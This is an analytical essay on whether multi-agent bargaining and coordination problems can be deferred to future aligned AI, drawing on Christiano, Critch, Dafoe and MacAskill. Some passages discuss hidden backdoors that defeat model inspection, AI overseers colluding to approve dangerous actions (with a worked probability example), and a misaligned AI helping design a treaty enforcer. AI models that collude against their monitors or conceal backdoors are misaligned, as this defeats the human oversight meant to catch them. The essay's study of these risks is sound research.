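# Leaving multi-agent coordination problems to future aligned AI

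## What would be left to later, and to whom

Much technical work on AI safety is about how to make one AI system do what its user wants. A smaller body of work is about what happens when many people, firms and states use such systems at once, and the systems have to share resources, strike deals or serve people who disagree. These multi-agent problems involve coordination, bargaining and aggregation among several parties, several AI systems, or both. Some researchers think they can mostly wait. Under their deferral argument, people should first learn to align one system with one user, then leave the multi-agent problems to the resulting aligned AI. Others doubt that this AI would help, or that its help would come in time.

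Anyone who allocates research effort has to take a position, if only by default, on whether to leave multi-agent problems to future aligned AI. A doctoral student does so when picking a thesis topic, a funder when splitting a budget between research on honesty in a single system and research on negotiation between systems, and a laboratory when deciding how many of its safety staff, if any, should think about other laboratories' AI. The answer can differ from one multi-agent problem to another, and "leave it to aligned AI" can mean several quite different plans, so it helps to define terms first.

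### Principals, delegates and intent alignment

A principal is a person, firm or state that an AI system acts for. A delegate is an AI system that negotiates or acts for a principal among other parties. If a tenant's AI system haggles over the rent with her landlord's, the tenant and the landlord are principals and the two systems are delegates. An AI research assistant that studies why such negotiations break down is not a delegate, because it represents nobody in them.

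The principal is not always obvious. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists the user, the designer and the company as candidates, and adds the people a system affects. If the landlord rents his delegate from a software firm, the delegate has two possible principals, and its actions also affect the tenant. Because several parties are involved, the paper concludes that alignment is a multi-agent problem from the start.

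Intent alignment sets that difficulty aside by fixing one principal in advance. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that an AI system is intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". The definition doesn't depend on the system's skill, so an assistant that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable is still intent-aligned. One that books a more expensive train because its maker earns a commission is not. Single-system alignment is the problem of making one system intent-aligned with one principal.

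### One or many humans, one or many systems

The usual classification of delegation to AI comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long research agenda on how AI could threaten human survival. They sort situations by how many humans delegate and how many AI systems they delegate to, always naming the humans first.

| Case | Example | A question the case raises |
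|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A manager and her AI assistant | Is the assistant trying to do what she wants? |
| Single/multi | One company and its fleet of delivery robots | Can the company switch off part of the fleet without making the rest dangerous? |
| Multi/single | A committee that oversees one powerful system | Does shutdown need everyone's consent, or can any member order it? |
| Multi/multi | Rival firms, each with its own trading algorithm | What will the algorithms do to one another, and to the market? |

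The middle rows are easy to underrate. Critch and Krueger compare shutdown to sick leave at a hospital, which can safely spare one doctor for a day but not all of them at once. A method that safely stops one machine may therefore be unsafe when its owner applies it to every machine at the same time. For the multi/multi row, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing parties.

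Counting humans and AI systems is harder than it looks in the table. An institution can count as a single human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one, but Critch and Krueger leave open when that condition holds. A laboratory whose board and staff want different things from the same model is arguably a multi/single case already. They count AI systems as separate when each runs on its own hardware or virtual machine and communicates a lot internally but relatively little with the others, so a thousand copies of one model can count as a thousand systems.

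One case also leads to another over time. Once somebody can direct a powerful AI system effectively, outsiders will want some control over it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. Either development turns single/single into multi/single. The makers can sell copies, and other research groups can replicate what they see working, which leads to multi/multi. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. Their argument is based on incentives, and they expect the change soon after single/single delegation works, but they don't estimate how soon.

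They also explain why they use "delegation" where others use "alignment". It is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means for one system to be aligned with five people who disagree, or for a group of systems to be aligned. The latter could mean that each system is aligned with its own principal, or that the whole group is aligned with everybody. Some papers use the word more broadly. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), for example, also uses it for fitting a model to diverse and changing values. Readers need to know which kind of alignment is meant when someone claims that aligned AI will sort out coordination, because on the broad reading the claim is close to true by definition.

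### What obedience does not settle

AI agents can be intent-aligned and still fail to cooperate. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study situations in which each principal hands all its decisions to one AI agent and the agents then interact. In their opening example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. Each car loses 3 points to congestion if both take the motorway, and 2 if both take the beachfront.

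Suppose each car's scores match its passenger's preferences exactly. If the other car takes the motorway, a car scores 3 on the motorway and 2 by the sea. If the other car goes by the sea, a car scores 6 on the motorway and 0 by the sea. The motorway is better either way, so both cars take it and each scores 3. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

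If the two cars split up, they would score 6 and 2, a higher average of 4. But the car by the sea would drop from 3 to 2, so the split is not a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Taking turns by the sea is a Pareto improvement, because each car then averages 4 over two days.

When cars take turns, the one whose turn it is to drive by the sea gains a point by taking the motorway instead. If the cars meet every morning for years, the prospect of losing the arrangement may be enough to hold it together. If they meet only twice, they need something else, such as a credible commitment. This is a promise that others have reason to believe, because the party that makes it cannot break it or would lose by breaking it.

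Sourbut and colleagues call it a control problem when an agent fails its own principal and a cooperation problem when agents fail to work well together. Either problem can come from a failure of alignment or of capability. A car that takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the sea view has the wrong preferences, while a car that miscalculates which route is faster lacks skill. Two cars may jam the same road because they cannot plan together, or because each prefers to have the motorway to itself.

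They then prove that perfect control puts no useful limit on how badly cooperation can go. There are games for two players with two actions each in which every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays flawlessly, the game has only one equilibrium, and the principals still lose almost everything they could have had. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.99 if both hold back and 0.01 if both press ahead, while a player who presses ahead alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Pressing ahead is always better by 0.01, so both do it, and each gets 0.98 less than if both had held back, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof establishes that such games exist, but not how often real delegates would find themselves in one.

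### Three small problems

Multi-agent problems differ in what is missing, and the differences matter for who could supply it later.

Take coordination first. Two AI laboratories would each slow down if the other did. Say that slowing together is worth 3 to each and racing together 1, while a laboratory that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Both slowing is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Moving from the race to the slowdown is a Pareto improvement, and once there neither laboratory wants to leave. What they lack is assurance: each has to believe that the other will really slow down. (In the prisoner's dilemma above, belief would not help, because a player gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does.)

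In a bargaining problem, the parties agree that they want a deal but disagree about which one. Suppose two states share an undersea gas field, and neither can drill without the other's consent. Any division that gives both something is a Pareto improvement on leaving the gas in the ground, so the states can't use that criterion to choose between 70/30 and 30/70. Commitment can do harm as well as good here. A state that credibly binds itself to demand 70 percent may get it, since the other must then choose between 30 percent and nothing. Sourbut and colleagues mention this use of commitment in passing, as a way to force an opponent to back down. When each side hurries to bind itself before the other does, the result is a commitment race.

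An aggregation problem can arise even when there is only one AI system and it is obedient. Suppose a city lets one system plan its transport spending. A new metro line is worth 10 to the 40 percent of residents who live near it and 3 to everyone else, while extra buses are worth 4 to everybody. The buses would win a majority vote, 60 to 40, but the metro has the higher average benefit, 5.8 to 4. However willing the system is to do what residents want, it still needs an aggregation rule, which is a rule that turns several parties' interests into one decision, and the residents' wishes about transport do not include one.

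Delegates raise a similar difficulty. Sourbut and colleagues show that agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable, alone and together, reach an outcome that no change could improve for one principal without hurting another. It need not be the outcome with the most total benefit to the principals. Perfect alignment in their sense fixes how an agent ranks outcomes but not the scale of its scores, so somebody has to decide how to convert between the agents' scales. If one agent scores from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 100, both may represent their principals faithfully, but when they maximise the sum of their scores, the second principal's wishes count for ten times as much.

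### Three things "leave it to aligned AI" can mean

One plan is to leave the research to AI research assistants. They would work out the theory of bargaining, design ways for rivals to check each other's promises, or compare aggregation rules, and people would put the results to use. This plan works only if the assistants are good enough and honest enough, and if their results arrive before people need to use them.

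Another option is to leave the negotiating to AI delegates. They would find a deal in each case as it comes up, without anyone solving bargaining in general, much as good lawyers negotiate without a theory of contracts. The delegates would need to be loyal and skilled, and they would also have to reach agreement with one another while each answers to a different principal.

The remaining plan is for people to choose the rules later, with advice from AI. Critch and Krueger give an example in which two teams each believe their own approach to AI is safer and more likely to succeed. A third party they both trust runs a system that helps them agree on which team would probably win a race. The teams then decide to merge, giving the likely winner slightly more influence. This plan works only if the choice is still open when the advice arrives and somebody has the standing to make it.

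People often confuse the research plan with the negotiating plan, since the same model could do both jobs. Critch and Krueger's distinction between the benefits of research and the benefits of deployment helps to separate them. Learning how to make one system serve one person helps people study the harder cases, and a research assistant adds to what they know about bargaining. Releasing many systems, each serving a different owner, immediately creates a multi/multi situation, whether or not anyone has studied it, and systems that negotiate for their owners are already taking part in the bargaining.

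The gas field shows how far the plans can diverge. Suppose the two states must agree within five years or lose the chance to drill, and that nobody yet knows what a fair division would be, given their different populations and costs. The theory of fair division can wait for AI research assistants. If good work arrives in the fourth year, the states have lost little. (Bring the deadline forward to next month and this is no longer so.)

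Now suppose that the governments leave the negotiating to delegates. To look firm, each government instructs its delegate this year to accept nothing below 60 percent, and publishes the code in a form that it cannot later change. Both delegates do exactly as their governments intended. No division can meet both demands, which add up to 120 percent, so the gas stays in the ground, although either state would have taken 40 percent over nothing. A wise delegate might have advised against the instruction, but only if its government had consulted it before publishing the code.

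That same act of publication determines whether the governments can wait and make the choice themselves in the fifth year, with AI advisers. They can still adopt whatever rule the advisers recommend if they have kept their delegates' instructions open to change. Otherwise, no delegate will be free to accept the recommendation, even if it is correct and on time.

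## The case for waiting, premise by premise

People who favour waiting want to align single systems first and work on bargaining between states or rival laboratories afterwards. They don't think the bargaining problems will be solved without effort. Their argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Misaligned AI is a larger danger than trouble among aligned systems, or an earlier one.
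2. Aligned AI will be much better than people at research and at negotiation.
3. It will arrive while the multi-agent problems are still open.
4. The parties will use it to cooperate.
5. Effort spent on multi-agent problems now is therefore mostly wasted, or would do more good if it went into alignment.

The conclusion contains two claims that need different support. The claim that current work is "mostly wasted" depends on premises 2 to 4. If skilled and loyal help arrives in time and the parties use it well, people's own work on bargaining will have been redundant, however great the danger from misalignment. But all three premises have to hold. If each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 51 percent, and multi-agent research done today keeps roughly half the value it would have if no help were coming.

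The claim that researchers "would do more good in alignment" relies on premise 1, but premise 1 isn't enough to support it, because the size of a risk doesn't determine where one more researcher would help most. Suppose, with made-up figures, that misalignment accounts for 20 points of risk and has a thousand people working on it, while multi-agent failures account for 5 points and have twenty. One more researcher might remove 0.01 points of the larger risk or 0.05 points of the smaller.

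Most of the premises are empirical, but they call for different evidence.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Misalignment is the larger or earlier danger | Empirical, plus a judgement of how bad each outcome is | Estimates of the likelihood and cost of each kind of failure |
| 2. Aligned AI will be much better at the work | Empirical | Experiments with AI negotiators; the record of AI research assistants |
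| 3. It will arrive in time | A forecast | The order in which AI becomes capable and trustworthy; commitments that parties make before then |
| 4. The parties will use it to cooperate | Empirical, with help from game theory | What loyal delegates do when their principals' interests clash |
| 5. Work now is wasted or misplaced | A comparison of costs and benefits | All of the above, plus how crowded each field is |

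Premise 2 also involves a question that no experiment can settle. An AI research assistant could tell a city what follows from majority voting and from maximising average benefit, but choosing between them is partly a question of values, which better research may not answer.

### How much of the danger is misalignment?

In 2021, Christiano guessed on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. If people got alignment as wrong as possible, he would expect to lose nearly everything.

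Christiano thinks of many of the later dangers as belonging to the next civilisation, which AI systems will largely run and which will have their help. Once AI speeds everything up, changes that used to take centuries may take a few years, and a nuclear war in that period would look to us now like an AI disaster. One can attribute the war to AI, but Christiano compared this to blaming a nuclear war on the industrial revolution.

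But he didn't leave everything to AI. Some risks arise early in the transition, before AI is competent enough to do much about them, and he told Filan that for these "a lot of the work falls to us". The one that scared him most was that people might go wrong in working out what they want and how to live together once machines do much of the thinking. A society that takes a bad path there may end up content with it, with nobody outside it to make it try again. So one of the best-known advocates of alignment work already makes an exception to premise 3.

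Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the ARCHES agenda, rejects premise 1. In a reply to Christiano, he put the largest share of his probability of existential failure, though not necessarily more than half, on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or makers.

### Christiano's reply to Critch

Along with this view, Critch published scores for AI research areas in a 2020 overview, rating each by how much it helps prevent disasters on the scale of human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, which trains a system on what its user wants, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences into a decision, got 7, and accountability in machine learning got 8. Areas involving more parties didn't always score higher. Interpretability, which tries to make a model's inner workings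 readable, also got 8, while multi-agent reinforcement learning got only 2 because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines.

Critch based his case partly on neglect. He expected the neglect score for preference learning to fall from 5 out of 10 in 2015 to 0 in 2030, because companies want systems that understand their customers. He expected the score for computational social choice to fall only from 7 to 4 over the same period.

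Christiano replied in the comments that alignment helps directly, because developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to build competent systems that do things nobody wants. Critch had worried that using aligned AI to make the world safer amounts to taking over the world. Christiano also opposed takeovers, but he thought this was a leap, since aligned AI could also help people negotiate and draft agreements without anyone seizing power.

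Christiano responded similarly to a harder point, Critch's fear that widespread aligned AI would make society so fast and complicated that people could no longer follow it or hold the economy to account. He suggested AI systems that represent people's interests in understanding the structure of society and intervening in it. He pointed out that building such a representative is itself a single/single alignment problem. For example, if a citizen can't read a four-thousand-page trade treaty, her AI system can read it and object on her behalf. Whether it does so faithfully is a question about one system and one principal.

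This is a good answer to the worry that people will be left uninformed. It is less helpful once ten million faithful representatives have each lodged objections that can't all be met, because somebody still needs a rule for aggregating them.

Critch replied that stronger individual agency doesn't by itself make a society healthier, and may speed up whatever it was heading for. He wanted systems designed from the start to fit into a society, which for him meant that outsiders could see what a system was doing and that it was beneficial and fair. Without that, he expected people to fight over it. He granted that a very well-aligned system might rebuild itself along these lines because its user would want it to, but he preferred not to bet on that. (He set out stories of such failures in 2021, and Christiano replied to those as well.)

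Christiano said his comments were not a defence of premise 5. When another commenter asked why anyone would put all their hopes on single/single alignment while the alternative was neglected, he answered that he wasn't taking a strong stand for doing so. He wanted to understand why Critch thought the alternative mattered so much more, even before counting neglect. He also called improving institutions directly, in ways that anticipate AI, one of the most important things anyone could do. He thought that making AI relatively better at the tasks that guide society well was among the most important kinds of research other than alignment. But he doubted that computer scientists were the best people for this work.

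Whether work now is misplaced also depends partly on how companies decide when to release a product, and Critch and Christiano disagreed about this. Critch thought companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed threshold, so progress on reliability mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities. On his view, a firm might release a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Research that raises reliability from 4 to 6 would then let the firm release the product at a speed of 4 instead of 6, and the released product would be more reliable. They were discussing robustness to unfamiliar conditions, but the same question arises for alignment. If Critch is right, progress on alignment also leaves less time for everything else. He based his view on a judgement that reliability dominates real deployment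 decisions, and neither of them offered data.

The other disagreement is about what early research is for. Critch argued that governments find it hard to demand what looks technically impossible. A company can more easily claim that nobody could comply with a demand when the methods needed are ten years of research away than when they are one year away. Early research could therefore change what is politically possible, even if an AI research assistant might one day redo it in a week. By then, companies may have settled on their designs and legislators may have moved on.

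### Keeping a share of the future

A risk of waiting is that less scrupulous actors may meanwhile take everything worth bargaining over. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, set out what would have to be true for this not to happen. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources must have an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later.

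The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and use the same strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. The proof only works if each player can do whatever the other can. That isn't guaranteed when people compete with unaligned AI, which is why Christiano called his version an assumption.

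It requires people to have AI that is aligned and about as capable as its unaligned rivals, and to want long-run influence. Someone who cares more about the next few years will have less influence over the far future, and Christiano accepted that this could give unaligned AI a one-time advantage. He also worried that people would give resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, or that many wouldn't bother to align their AI even after others had learned how.

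Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's on these questions, thought the one-time advantage could be very harmful. If people would wish on reflection that they had cared more about the long term, a single early loss might deprive them of much of the future's potential value. He also saw a deeper problem, which is that an AI system that respects its user's mistakes will lose ground to one with no user to respect, and a user can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for her to understand.

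Christiano answered that he had in mind a request closer to "gain influence that I can use later, and keep me in control of it", with the AI left to find the means, than to "start a car company". That deals with the problem of a user who picks the wrong business. But it depends heavily on the AI understanding what it means for her to be in control, particularly when she can't tell whether she still is.

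If the assumption holds, it supports premise 3 in one respect, because people who put off the hard questions keep their say in the answers. But the assumption is about each group's share of resources, and conflict can shrink the total. Suppose two groups with equally good aligned AI each control half of the world's resources, and they fight a war that destroys 60 percent of those resources. Each group still has half of what remains, but that is only 20 percent of the original total. Copying a rival's strategy doesn't help here and can do harm. If the rival's best move is to commit early to an extreme demand, copying it means making the same kind of commitment, which leads to a commitment race.

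### Deciding slowly while AI competes

In 2021 Christiano described a larger goal he hoped alignment would serve, which he called decoupling deliberation from competition. By deliberation he meant people thinking about what they want, learning from one another and settling their disagreements. Competition included making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. He feared that competition would speed up as AI took it over, and that people would turn into whatever competes best without having decided to.

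Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but they would have to halt both fighting and any economic growth that might later give one of them an edge. Christiano thought this was too much to count on. With aligned AI, they could instead have their systems compete for them, making money, fighting if necessary and keeping Alice and Bob safe. Alice and Bob could then spend years deciding what they want before telling their systems how to use the influence gained in the meantime.

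This is probably the most attractive picture of what waiting could achieve, though Christiano acknowledged its weaknesses. It works only if the AI systems can protect people from the harmful effects of the competition. Persuasion also falls on both sides of the division, because Alice and Bob need to talk to each other to think well, but each has a motive to mislead the other. He didn't think intent alignment solves this, and he saw no clean solution.

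He also had misgivings about what would happen if decoupling succeeded. People who reason badly are currently at a disadvantage in competition, but after decoupling, a community with terrible habits of thought would no longer lose ground because of them. On balance, he still favoured decoupling.

The most important difficulty for deferral is that the balance of power may be settled before people can agree to share it. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with 90 percent of all influence or with 10. Before they know which, both might willingly promise that the winner will give the loser 30 percentage points. But if they deliberate slowly while their systems compete at full speed, they may learn who won before they make that promise. If Alice has won, she no longer has a selfish reason to make it, and the chance for that agreement is permanently lost.

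Christiano suggested a quick minimal pact, in which both sides agree not to learn the result until they have reached a fuller agreement. He also suggested allocating resources long afterwards, according to a prediction of what the two sides would have agreed to before knowing the result. He called such ideas weird and said he had no real story for coping with the problem. So on his account, at least one bargain may be available only before aligned AI has provided its help.

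### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

A more optimistic view is that AI will be so good at cooperating that these worries won't apply. Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, called this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The hypothesis is that as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, its skill at cooperating grows almost without limit, until AGI systems can solve global coordination problems among themselves. If that is true, he said, people can push to solve safety and alignment, "and then AGI will solve the rest".

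That is the strongest form of premises 2 and 4. Dafoe stated the hypothesis to examine it and argued against relying on it.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the case for optimism. Cooperation is useful for almost any task, so developers who want useful agents will end up training them to cooperate. AI systems can exchange far more words than human negotiators would tolerate. It may also be easier for them to make believable promises. A model's owner can run copies of it through a thousand test cases, show the other side that it always honours a certain kind of deal, and then send an identical copy to negotiate.

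Dafoe agreed that some cooperative skill will come as a by-product, but he gave several reasons why AI systems might find cooperation harder than people do. People share a biology and much of a culture, can often read one another, and want a fairly narrow range of things. AI systems could have unfamiliar goals, and a negotiating system has little reason to let the other side inspect its internals. Inspection might not help anyway, because a developer can give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour. Dafoe thought a backdoor could be subtle enough to reverse the meaning of everything an inspector reads.

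He also pointed out that most people have diminishing returns, so they wouldn't bet a whole company on an even chance of doubling it, while an AI system might be indifferent. Negotiators who are indifferent to such bets have much less room to find a deal. Suppose the two states could fight over their gas field, each with an even chance of taking all of it. If a state's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, the fight is worth the same to it as a guaranteed quarter of the field. Two such states would both prefer any division between 25/75 and 75/25 to a fight. If satisfaction rises in direct proportion to the share, the fight is worth half the field to each, and only an equal split is acceptable to both. If the fight would also destroy a tenth of the gas, the range of acceptable shares widens, but only to between 45 and 55 percent.

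Dafoe distinguished being nice from being skilled at cooperation, so the apparent friendliness of today's chatbots doesn't show that they are skilled at it. A principal who sends a delegate into a negotiation wants it to be loyal to her rather than nice to the other party, so he expected competition to favour loyal delegates over generous ones. Whether two loyal delegates can find a deal efficiently depends on their skill, and he called the skill of current systems an open question.

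He concluded only that people will develop some alignment and some cooperative skill by default, and that extra early work can bring either forward relative to how powerful the systems are.

Neither Christiano nor Dafoe holds the strong form of the deferral argument. In Christiano's weaker version, alignment is a direct and important contribution and aligned AI will help with agreements, but other work is still worth doing. Dafoe also hopes AI will help, but rejects the inference that people can leave coordination problems to it. Jesse Clifton and colleagues, who study conflict between AI systems, reject that inference more pointedly because they think intent-aligned AI could itself lock in disastrous bargaining decisions.

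### What success might look like

The hopeful proposals are more specific than "AI will sort it out", and each one supplies something that human negotiators lack.

Secrecy is one obstacle that AI might remove. Suppose a tenant would pay up to 1,100 a month and her landlord would accept 900. A deal is possible, but each hides the true figure for fear that the other will exploit it, so they haggle, bluff and sometimes walk away. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe suggested putting the two sides' AI delegates in a box that can output only a proposed deal or a notice that there is none. The delegates can speak freely because they are then deleted, along with everything they have learned.

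How much the box reveals depends on how it picks the price. If it always picks the midpoint, the tenant can work out from a rent of 1,000 exactly what her landlord would have accepted, since she knows her own limit. A price drawn at random from the range between the two limits would reveal less. The box also doesn't prevent lying. Unless the delegates can check each other's claims inside it, the tenant can instruct hers to claim that she can pay no more than 950. Dafoe's related idea of a mediator trusted by both sides allows that the parties might prove what they tell it.

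Other deals fail because neither side can trust the other to keep its word, as when two laboratories would both slow down if they could believe each other. Dafoe credited Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-term effects of AI, with the most compelling answer he had heard. Under this plan, each side's AI helps build a third AI from scratch, in a way that lets both sides verify it has no backdoor or secret bias. The parties then give it the power to make the decisions they could not trust each other with.

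This kind of treaty would be very valuable, as Wiblin said, but it requires the ability to find a well-hidden backdoor, which Dafoe had just described as doubtful. Alignment work and multi-agent work are hard to separate here, because better tools for inspecting a single model would make such a treaty possible. In that respect, those who want alignment first have a good case.

A fictional treaty in *AI 2027* has made the idea familiar. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expect superhuman AI to have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In their detailed forecast scenario, the American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between the two sides. Neither later orders nor retraining can change that purpose. At least one reader has concluded that, once alignment is solved, a superintelligence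 should find coordination no harder than anything else it does.

The scenario is weak support for that. It is a story, so it shows what its writers find plausible, not what anyone can build. In one version, the American system is aligned and the Chinese one is not, so the governments are relying on a treaty partly designed by a system that serves neither of them. In a later variant, both national systems advise their governments to build Consensus-1 and the world flourishes, which is closer to what premise 4 requires. Even there, the feature that makes the enforcer credible also makes its terms permanent, so if the negotiators have forgotten something important, nobody can correct it.

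### When better cooperation is bad news

Greater skill at cooperation can harm outsiders, because cooperation benefits those who take part. For example, two landlords whose delegates cooperate perfectly may settle on a higher rent for every tenant in town. Dafoe acknowledged this in the 80,000 Hours interview, and added that AI systems that cooperate far better with one another than with people might leave people out of the bargain altogether. He still thought that more skill for everyone does good on balance, as trade does, but he called this a hypothesis that needs investigation.

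Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, raised another reason for caution in the discussion of Critch's 2020 overview. She thought that a world with many powerful AI systems, though far fewer than there are people, would need those systems to be good at coordinating with one another. Sufficiently capable AI might be good at this automatically, but that is not guaranteed. She added that if the alignment of the individual systems is flawed, it might be better for people if the systems coordinate badly.

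AI systems that are good at cooperating could weaken oversight. Many safety plans use AI systems to check other AI systems, sometimes by majority vote. Suppose three overseers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous action. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.8 percent of the time. If they cooperate so well that any one of them can get the other two to approve the action, the figure is about 27 percent, which is worse than with a single overseer. Dafoe thought such collusion was probably one of the biggest drawbacks of his own research programme from the standpoint of AGI safety.

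Kosoy's point gives the deferral argument some support that doesn't depend on premises 2 to 4. Even if AI would come too late or be too partisan to solve multi-agent problems for us, there is a reason not to train AI systems to cooperate with one another until somebody can tell whether they are aligned. But this reason applies only to the AI systems' own skills, not to a theory of bargaining that people write and read or to better institutions for reaching agreements, since neither makes it easier for three overseers to collude.

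## Checking whether trusted help would arrive in time

Premise 3 of the deferral argument is a forecast. Aligned AI may be excellent at bargaining theory and still arrive too late to help two states meet a deadline. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which of the problems that advanced AI will bring can wait for aligned superintelligence, meaning aligned AI that is far smarter than people. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. The problems and the help would then both come quickly, and a lot would depend on which came first.

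In a stark version of the deferral argument, misaligned superintelligence would make all other problems irrelevant and aligned superintelligence would solve them, so only alignment needs work now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some kinds of work. If AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, a chemist who screens compounds by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping human preferences until later, because both will probably come late in the period of fast progress, but they would like a few people to build up expertise in these areas.

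### Early problems and closing windows

Waiting fails most plainly when a problem arises before AI can manage it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may well be able to disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern that disruption competently. They also worry that a group seeking power might use moderately capable AI to entrench itself in control of a country or an AI company. The group would then control the later superintelligence too, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because people seeking power start out with some.

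Sometimes people can delay the problem instead of trying to get help sooner. For example, states could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave more time to work out with AI how to govern space. But postponing also requires rivals to agree, and they would have to do so without the help they are waiting for.

The best chance to deal with a problem can also come long before the problem does. One reason, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that early decisions set precedents. The norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons may affect how many armed drones they build later. Major new agreements on outer space are likely by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiators thinking of a few mining companies could end up writing the rules for a far larger space economy.

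This test shows that early action matters, but not that it is good. A precedent can last 60 years even if its drafters misunderstood the problem. If nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like, a temporary rule with a review date may be the better early step.

Another reason is that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results. The regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, however urgent the matter. People are also slow to learn and slow to replace. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so those in office shortly before superintelligence arrives will probably still be there afterwards.

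MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch by imagining that all the technological change from 1925 to 2025 had happened when it did, but that people had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have faced the same inventions and crises with about a tenth of the time to think about them.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse's remaining test, the veil of ignorance, concerns agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a state would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. After the race, the winner has nothing to gain from sharing, the same problem that Christiano's Alice and Bob had.

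The chance to make a deal need not disappear all at once. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning everything and China a 20 percent chance, and that each state's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share. A guaranteed 80/20 split is then worth 0.89 to the United States and 0.45 to China, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 if they take their chances, so both should sign.

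Now suppose a technical breakthrough raises the American chance of winning to 95 percent. The same split is still worth 0.89 to the United States, but taking its chances is now worth 0.95, so it refuses. It would accept a guaranteed share of a little over 90 percent. That leaves China with less than 10 percent, half of what it could have had before the breakthrough. As the outcome becomes more certain, the most the likely loser can get shrinks towards nothing.

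The promise has to bind a winner who will later want to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a commitment credible is very challenging, and they hope AI could help. But if AI good enough to enforce the deal appears only near the end of the race, most of the time available to make the deal will have passed.

### Four steps from capable AI to useful help

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate the length of most of these gaps. To apply their tests to a particular problem, it helps to divide "help arrives" into four steps: AI that can do the work exists, people have good grounds to trust it for that work, the parties to the problem can get it, and they use it.

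Suppose the two states with the undersea gas field now have 18 months to agree on how to divide it. AI that can design a good division appears in month 10. Testers need 6 more months to establish that it can be trusted. Adoption takes another 6 months, 3 for both governments to get secure access and 3 for their negotiators to start relying on it.

| Month | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | Capable AI exists |
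| 16 | Testers have good grounds to trust it |
| 18 | The deadline passes |
| 19 | Both governments have access |
| 22 | Both negotiating teams use it |

The help comes 4 months after the deadline, although capable AI existed 8 months before it. Anyone who tracked only AI capabilities would have thought there was plenty of time.

Faster AI progress would bring help in time only if the deadline stayed where it is. If capable AI then appeared in month 6, help would arrive in month 18, just in time. But the deadline often depends on when the AI appears. Suppose the states have to agree because the same AI will also design robots that, 8 months after it appears, let either state drain the field alone. Bringing the AI forward by 4 months then brings the deadline forward by 4 months too, and the help is as late as before. Turning capable AI into useful help still takes 12 months, and the states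 have only 8. They could shorten the 12 months by arranging access while the tests are still running.

How long it takes to trust an AI system depends on the task. If an AI research assistant proposes a division and a proof that the division is fair by some definition, mathematicians from both states can check the proof even if they distrust the assistant. They will find it harder to tell whether the assistant left out a better division. In bargaining, both governments also have to trust the system. If one has tested it for a year, the other may still have no reason to trust it, particularly if a company in the first government's country built it.

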